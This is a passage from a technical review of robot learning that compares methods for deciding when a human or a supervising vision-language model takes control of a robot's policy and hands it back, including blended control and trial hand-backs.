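Engineers could test the explanation directly with recordings like those from *I3L*, which include what the robot observed and what the policy proposed throughout each intervention. They could work out when AutoIntervene would have handed control back, cut each correction short at that point, and train one policy on the full corrections and another on the shortened ones. The takeovers would be identical, so any difference between the policies would come from the extra time the person spent in control.

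### A direct test of the switches

Tang and Zhi tested the switching rules on one part of one task, opening the lid of the box. They compared AutoIntervene with versions of LazyDAgger and RND-DAgger that they had adapted to the robot.

RND-DAgger, the method by Biré and colleagues, decides both switches by measuring novelty with a pair of neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, so its output for a given state is arbitrary but always the same. The second learns to reproduce those outputs for states in the training data. It does this well in similar states and badly elsewhere, so the novelty of a state s is

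‖f(s) − g(s)‖²,

where f(s) and g(s) are the two outputs. The expert takes over when novelty rises above a threshold. The robot gets control back once novelty has stayed at or below the same threshold for W steps in a row.

In the racing game, the wait W was 30 steps, or about 3 seconds. The wait matters because novelty can hover around the threshold. For the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, removing the wait raised the number of interventions from 708 to 1,985. Novelty depends only on the state, so the robot can get control back in a familiar state where its policy is about to do something wrong.

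Biré and colleagues ran their own comparison of automatic and manual switching, with a human expert supervising the racing car. RND-DAgger, which switches automatically, and HG-DAgger, in which the expert decides when to switch, produced similar policies from similar numbers of demonstrations. RND-DAgger took less of the expert's time, because the expert didn't have to watch the policy drive and the game could run faster than normal.

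In the lid-opening test, Tang and Zhi ran each method ten times with the box moved 5 centimetres, so that the robot's grasp would fail, and ten times with no disturbance. In the disturbed runs, a takeover was valid if it came after the box moved and no later than 3 seconds after the failed grasp. A hand-back was valid if it came after the operator had put the box back and guided the gripper to the lid.

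The team scored each method by recall and precision. For hand-backs,

recall = V / (V + M) and precision = V / (V + E),

where V is the number of valid hand-backs, M the number that should have happened but did not, and E the number of extra ones. A method with low recall leaves the operator driving when the robot could continue, or gives control back at the wrong time. A method with low precision makes many hand-backs that it should not. The recall figures count only runs with a valid takeover.

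| Method | Takeover recall | Hand-back recall | Hand-back precision | Undisturbed runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 of 10 |
| LazyDAgger | 0.40 | 0.00 | no hand-backs | 8 of 10 |
| RND-DAgger, W = 5 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9 of 10 |
| RND-DAgger, W = 30 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 9 of 10 |
| AutoIntervene without the action check | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 of 10 |
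| AutoIntervene without the visual check | 0.00 | no valid takeovers | no hand-backs | 0 of 10 |

AutoIntervene made one valid takeover and one valid hand-back in every disturbed run, but ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%.

LazyDAgger's hand-back recall of zero is based on only four runs, the ones in which it made a valid takeover. A method that handed back control correctly half the time would miss all four about 6% of the time. There is still good reason to expect poor recall, because the policy's actions continued to differ from the operator's while the operator was fixing the problem, which led LazyDAgger to keep the operator in control.

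With the longer wait, RND-DAgger made a valid hand-back in six of its eight chances. Its precision of 0.12 implies about 50 hand-backs in total, the number ten runs would produce if each reached the test's limit of five takeovers and hand-backs. Control went back and forth because novelty kept crossing the single threshold.

These settings may have put RND-DAgger at a disadvantage. Tang and Zhi followed its published rule of setting the threshold at twice the average novelty in the training data. Biré and colleagues had chosen that value for simulated tasks in which the policy received a list of measurements, and they left camera images to future work. Since RND-DAgger interrupted nine of the ten undisturbed runs, the threshold was probably too low for this robot.

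Removing the action check gave the most useful result for hand-backs. Takeover recall barely changed, but hand-back recall and precision both fell to 0.56, which corresponds to five valid hand-backs in nine chances, plus four at the wrong time. Tang and Zhi explain that the scene can look normal again before the policy proposes a suitable movement. The samples are small, but if the check made no difference, a gap as large as the one between five out of nine without it and ten out of ten with it would occur only about 3% of the time.

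Without the visual check, the system never called the operator after the box moved out of place. The policy was still proposing movements that resembled successful ones.

The lid test did not include manual switching, so nobody scored the operator's own hand-backs by the same standard. Only the seven-task comparison included both manual and automatic hand-backs, and it measured how well the retrained policies worked alone. The lid test also counted a hand-back as valid based on what the operator had done with the box and gripper, whether or not the robot then opened the lid. AutoIntervene did not call the operator a second time in any disturbed run, which suggests that the robot coped without more help, but AutoIntervene itself determined whether the robot needed help.

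### Resembling a success is not the same as succeeding

AutoIntervene doesn't estimate the robot's chance of success. Its 30% limits are percentiles of scores from successful demonstrations, so just passing them doesn't mean a proposal has a 70% chance of working. The memory contains no failed runs by the policy, so the software can't check whether similar proposals have often failed.

For example, the robot may be holding a wooden plant above its slot and propose lowering it in the usual way. If the plant has slipped slightly in the gripper, the images and the movement could both be similar enough to past successes to pass the check, and the plant would still jam. The check also looks only 1.3 seconds ahead, so if run just after the grasp, it would miss the soup-can robot's later halt.

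The policy also learned by imitating the same runs that make up the memory, so its proposals, including some that fail, will tend to resemble those runs. The action check is good at catching a policy whose actions no longer fit the task, but probably less good at catching one that imitates a demonstration closely and misses by a few millimetres. If the operator has left the objects in a new but harmless arrangement, the check can also reject a proposal that would work.

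Outcomes provide more direct evidence. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained software to choose between leaving a robot's policy in control and using either of two automatic forms of help. The software learns the value of each option from the rewards that follow, so both the policy's successes and its failures affect its estimated value. On five tasks with a physical arm, the trained policies succeeded 89.67% of the time on average. An earlier version, which learned its values beforehand and kept them fixed during this training, reached 83.67%. Programs provided almost all the help, with a human intervention rate of 0.77%, so the software could learn from many switches without interrupting a person each time.

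## Blended control and trial hand-backs

Most of the methods so far are meant to improve predictions of what the robot will do or the choice of when to hand back control. Designers can also accept that predictions will sometimes be wrong and limit the consequences. In blended control, the person and the robot steer at the same time, so the person is already at the controls if the robot starts to go wrong. In a trial hand-back, the robot gets full control for a short time, and the supervisor takes over again if it makes no progress.

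### Mixing two commands

The usual blend is a weighted average,

a = β a_R + (1 − β) a_H,

where a_R is the robot's command and a_H is the person's. The weight β runs from 0 (the person alone) to 1 (the robot alone). As *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) points out, ordinary switching is the special case in which the weight jumps from one extreme to the other.

Suppose a person pushes a robot arm to the right at 10 centimetres per second, while the robot's policy commands the same speed to the left. If β, the robot's share of control, is 0.2, the arm moves right at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 centimetres per second. At β = 0.5 it stops, and at β = 0.6 it moves left at 2 centimetres per second. After a full hand-back, it would move left at 10. The blend therefore gives the person more time to notice the disagreement than a full hand-back would.

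*SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) used this blend for robot arms that help disabled people with everyday tasks. The user starts a task with a joystick, and the robot does more of the work if the task looks familiar. One neural network infers the task from the user's commands alone, because the robot's own commands would count as evidence that the user wanted to go wherever the robot was heading. A second network predicts what the user would do next. A third compares the latest command with past behaviour and sets β. If the command looks unfamiliar, β falls towards zero and control returns to the user.

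With SARI, the software has to predict what the user wants, and the user never presses a hand-back button. Wrong predictions can still cause trouble. In one trial, an older method that could recognise only two goals mistook a movement towards a drawer for one towards a notepad. The user kept pushing towards the drawer, the robot kept pushing back, and the arm got stuck. This is a continuous version of the conflict for control seen with rescue robots. After six examples of the drawer task, SARI could do most of the task.

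In a second study, ten people used a robot arm to drop a lemon into a pan, pour from a soup can and stir. Jonnavittula and colleagues capped β, the weight given to the robot's input, at 0.6 so that users could always steer. On tasks the robot had not learned, a rival method called CASA kept β close to the cap, and people took longer than they did without help. SARI kept β much lower on these tasks, and nine of the ten people preferred it.

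Even with the cap, a confident robot can be hard to overrule. In the example above, the person would have to command 15 centimetres per second just to hold the arm still. If the person wants to reach a new goal g* but the robot heads for a familiar goal g, and both slow down in proportion to the remaining distance, the arm stops at a distance of

β × |g* − g|

from where the person wants it. With goals 10 centimetres apart and β = 0.6, that is 6 centimetres. A real user would probably see the gap and push harder. SARI gives up control more readily when the goals are far apart, so its largest errors come when a new goal is close to a familiar one.

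### Correcting a robot hand while the policy keeps working

*Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for correcting a robot with two arms and two human-like hands, each with 21 joints. The operator wears gloves that track the fingers and presses a foot pedal to intervene. If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's hand is open, copying the operator's pose would make it drop the drill.

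The system avoids this by copying changes in pose. It records the positions of the operator's hand and the robot's hand at the moment of takeover, then moves the robot's fingers by as much as the operator's have moved since. The robot's hand stays still if the operator's does.

For the arms, the system adds the operator's wrist movement to the policy's target:

target = policy's target + operator's correction.

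The correction depends on how fast the wrist is moving, so it fades when the wrist stops. The operator can nudge the arm sideways while the policy keeps moving it forwards, whereas a weighted average would weaken both movements. In "copilot" mode, the policy controls most of the motion and the operator makes small corrections, while in "full takeover" mode the operator's commands dominate.

On a task with a bread clip, switching directly to the operator's pose at takeover changed the robot hand's joint command by 0.0438 on average. The new method changed it by 0.000068, which is the 99.8% cut in jitter that the abstract reports. On a drill task, the cut was 99.0%. Direct switching often made the robot drop a tool or loosen its finger on the drill's trigger, while the new method almost always kept the grasp stable.

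Operators also picked up and placed small parts faster with the new method (42.8 seconds compared with 52.9) and had to repeat one grasp instead of eight over ten trials. They were slightly less successful at pressing the drill's trigger (eight times in ten compared with ten in ten).

None of these figures measures the release of control. Li and colleagues use "post-intervention" for the period after control passes to the operator. The robot must have gone back to its policy between the three takeovers in each trial, but they report the jump in commands only for the takeovers and do not report how often the policy failed after a release.

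They did measure how useful the corrections were for training. Across three long tasks, policies trained on an hour of corrections did 19% better on average than policies trained on ordinary demonstrations. Copilot corrections generally worked better than full takeovers, perhaps because they kept the robot closer to states it would reach by itself. Keeping it close to those states could also make a hand-back easier, but nobody has tested this.

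A smooth release has to be designed separately from a smooth takeover. In *I3L*, after the half-second release delay, the single-arm robot's software discards the policy's old plan, and the robot holds still until the policy has made a new one from the corrected position. Ai and colleagues blend commands on their two-armed robot only during takeovers, shifting from the policy's commands to the operator's over two seconds.

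### People have to predict the blend too

A person using blended control has to predict the robot's command, how much weight it will have, and how the robot will move when that command is combined with their own. If that weight, β, changes with the software's confidence, the same push on the joystick can have a different effect a moment later.

Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, shows that blending two safe commands can produce a dangerous one. Suppose a person steers left around an obstacle while the software steers right. Either route is safe, but their average goes into the obstacle. A similar problem could arise if a supervisor reaches for the left side of an object and the policy reaches for the right. Trautman adds that it can be very hard to predict when a blend will cause a collision.

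The problem arises because the blend uses only the robot's preferred route. According to *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015), nothing guarantees that the person will choose that route or one close to it. Trautman's alternative considers several possible routes for both the person and the robot and chooses the most likely combination. In the obstacle example, the robot could follow the person to the left even though it slightly preferred the right. The person would then predict a choice between sensible routes, which is probably easier than predicting an average. But Trautman's scenarios are thought experiments and don't show how well people would predict the robot's choice.

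In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people steered a robot arm towards objects with a joystick. Giving the robot's input more weight improved their performance but made them feel less in control. A common explanation in psychology is that people feel in control when the result of an action matches what they expected.

Collier and colleagues suggest tracking the angle between the person's command and the arm's actual movement. If the person pushes right and the robot pushes forwards equally hard, the angle is 18 degrees when the robot's weight is 0.25, 45 degrees at 0.5 and 72 degrees at 0.75. Even when the angle is large, a person who knows the robot well might still predict the movement correctly.

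In Collier and colleagues' system, the arm moves only while the person pushes the joystick. Someone who is surprised can stop the arm by letting go, even if the robot's weight is set to 1. With SARI, the robot can continue when the user lets go. A wrong forecast therefore does less harm in the first system, but the person can never leave the robot to work alone.

### Returning control on trial

A trial hand-back leaves the robot to work alone, but someone or something has to check on it. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model for this. Their system, RoboHarness-Zero, supervises a policy in simulated kitchens without retraining it. In the main tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supervised the policy Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

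The policy starts with the full instruction. After every 160 control steps, or eight seconds of simulated movement, the model checks the camera images for progress on the current part of the task. If there is none, it can reword the instruction. After two physical failures, such as missed grasps, it can take over and move the robot with short programs that it writes. It can take over earlier if the robot drops something, moves unsafely or picks up the wrong object.

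In one run, the instruction was to put a suitable tool for peeling a cucumber on the cutting board. The robot reached for a knife, and still delivered the knife after the model prompted it for "the green-handled peeler". The model then took over, guided the gripper to the peeler and handed control back to the policy, which finished the task.

The hand-back has five steps:

1. The model moves the robot until the target is in view and within reach.
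2. It keeps hold of any object already in the gripper.
3. It restates the instruction for the current part of the task.
4. It returns control to the policy.
5. It checks for progress after a short window of new actions.

The first three steps try to improve the robot's chance of success, and the last limits the loss if it fails. In the earlier invented example, a failure lost 60 seconds, so it was worth spending 5 more seconds to raise the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.95. If a check limits the loss to 13 seconds, the extra work saves only about 2 seconds on average (0.15 × 13), less than the 5 it takes. The supervisor should now hand back control at once, and overrating the robot no longer changes the decision.

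The check has to measure the right kind of progress. In one development run, the robot had to put a loaf in a basket and carry the basket to a counter. An early version of the system counted holding the loaf as progress, even after the robot had driven away from the basket. The current version measures whether the loaf is getting closer to the basket. This would also catch the soup-can robot that grasps the can and then halts.

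### How skill records limit a takeover

Before supervising a policy, Shen and colleagues run it alone on 65 simple tasks, 15 times each, and record how often it succeeds at each skill and how long it usually takes. These records affect how long a takeover can last and what the model can do during it.

A takeover can last up to 1.5 times as long as the policy usually needs for that skill. If the policy usually opens a drawer in 10 seconds, for example, the model gets 15. If there is no record of the policy's usual time, the model gets 25 seconds. It must stop sooner if it makes no progress for 7.5 seconds, drops something or moves unsafely. It can get a short extension while carrying an object to its destination.

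The records guide how much of each stage of a task the model does itself. If the policy is good at a skill, the model only brings the hand into position and leaves the delicate contact to the policy. If the policy is weak at the skill or has no record for it, the model can also grasp, place or pour by itself.

In 80 runs supervised by another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, only 16 of the 261 distinct steps matched a measured skill. The general limits therefore mattered more than the records of individual skills.

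### Results and what the team left untested

In 200 simulated scenes, the policy succeeded 115 times alone and 141 times with Astra supervising, a rise from 57.5% to 70.5%. With Sol supervising, it succeeded 126 times. Four other policies were tested on 50 of the scenes with Astra, and their success rates each rose by 8 to 10 percentage points. Across these four policies, only one of the 59 successes achieved alone became a failure with Astra.

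With Astra, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 37 scenes where it had failed alone, but failed in 11 where it had succeeded alone. For comparison, the team ran the same software without a vision-language model, with the original instruction repeated every eight seconds. That version succeeded 113 times. The table groups the changes in outcome by the strongest help Astra gave.

| Strongest help from Astra | Scenes gained | Scenes lost | Gains also made without a model |
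|---|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Rewording the instruction | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Takeover | 15 | 9 | 3 |

Most of the gains from watching alone were probably due to chance, since the version without a model achieved nearly all of them. Rewording and takeovers seem to have helped more. Takeovers gained only six scenes overall, but the model used them for harder problems. The 11 lost scenes also failed in the version without a model, so the interventions may not have caused all the losses.

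That comparison was the only ablation. The team did not remove rewording, takeovers or skill records individually, or test a hand-back without the progress check. The results support the system as a whole but don't show how much the trial hand-backs contributed.

The policy clearly failed after some hand-backs. In five cases, it could not find the target or chose the wrong one, although the model is supposed to put the target in view first. In the runs supervised by Sol, the team examined 25 failed skills that led to a takeover. The robot recovered in nine cases and did not in 14, and the other two were unclear.

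A good robot also leaves less room for mistaken interventions. Let b be the policy's success rate alone, r the share of its successes that survive supervision, and s the share of its failures that supervision rescues. Supervision improves the overall success rate when

(1 − b)s > b(1 − r).

With Astra's rescue rate of 43.5%, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had to keep at least 68% of its successes to break even, and it kept 90.4%. At the same rescue rate, a policy that succeeds 95% of the time alone would have to keep about 98%.

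### When a trial is safe

A trial works when the supervisor can notice an error before it does lasting damage, and can then undo it. If a slow robot arm puts the bread on the wrong counter during an eight-second trial, the supervisor can move the bread back and loses little more than those eight seconds.

A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers about 133 metres in eight seconds. Checking more often would help, but taking control back can be dangerous too. Trautman describes a distracted driver who looks up, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. With ordinary switching, the driver gets full control just as they are making this mistake.

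The time each check takes also matters. RoboHarness-Zero spent 87% of its running time waiting for the vision-language model. A simulated kitchen can be paused during these waits, but they would be a problem in moving traffic.

Slow tasks can also go wrong too quickly for a person to step in during a trial hand-back. In an earlier test, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 was working without supervision when it put a pitcher in a cabinet, and the pitcher tipped over and fell after the robot let go. A progress check would have come too late to prevent the fall. Spilling hot soup is similar, because taking over again cannot undo the spill.

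Supervisors can still use trials for the reversible parts of such tasks. A robot could carry a covered pan to the table on trial, then stop before removing the lid and pouring. The supervisor could do the pouring or wait for stronger evidence that the robot can do it. People may also prefer this arrangement. In a survey of 21 people about household robots, *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) found that respondents cared more about keeping a sense of control when a task seemed riskier.

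### Does a supervising model face the same guess?

A vision-language model, like a human supervisor, can't tell what the policy will do next and can leave the robot in an unfamiliar position by taking over.

The model does have some advantages. It has whatever skill records are available, and it can check every run at regular intervals, which a person might find tedious. A better model also seems to help, since Astra rescued 37 of the policy's 85 failures and Sol rescued 23, while both kept about 90% of its successes. But Shen and colleagues did not ask either model to predict whether the policy would succeed after a hand-back, so the difference could come from better corrections rather than better forecasts.

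Software can also check what actions the policy would take next before handing back control, as AutoIntervene does. RoboHarness-Zero's hand-back steps don't include this check. Adding it could prevent some bad trials, such as ones where the policy is about to reach for the wrong object.
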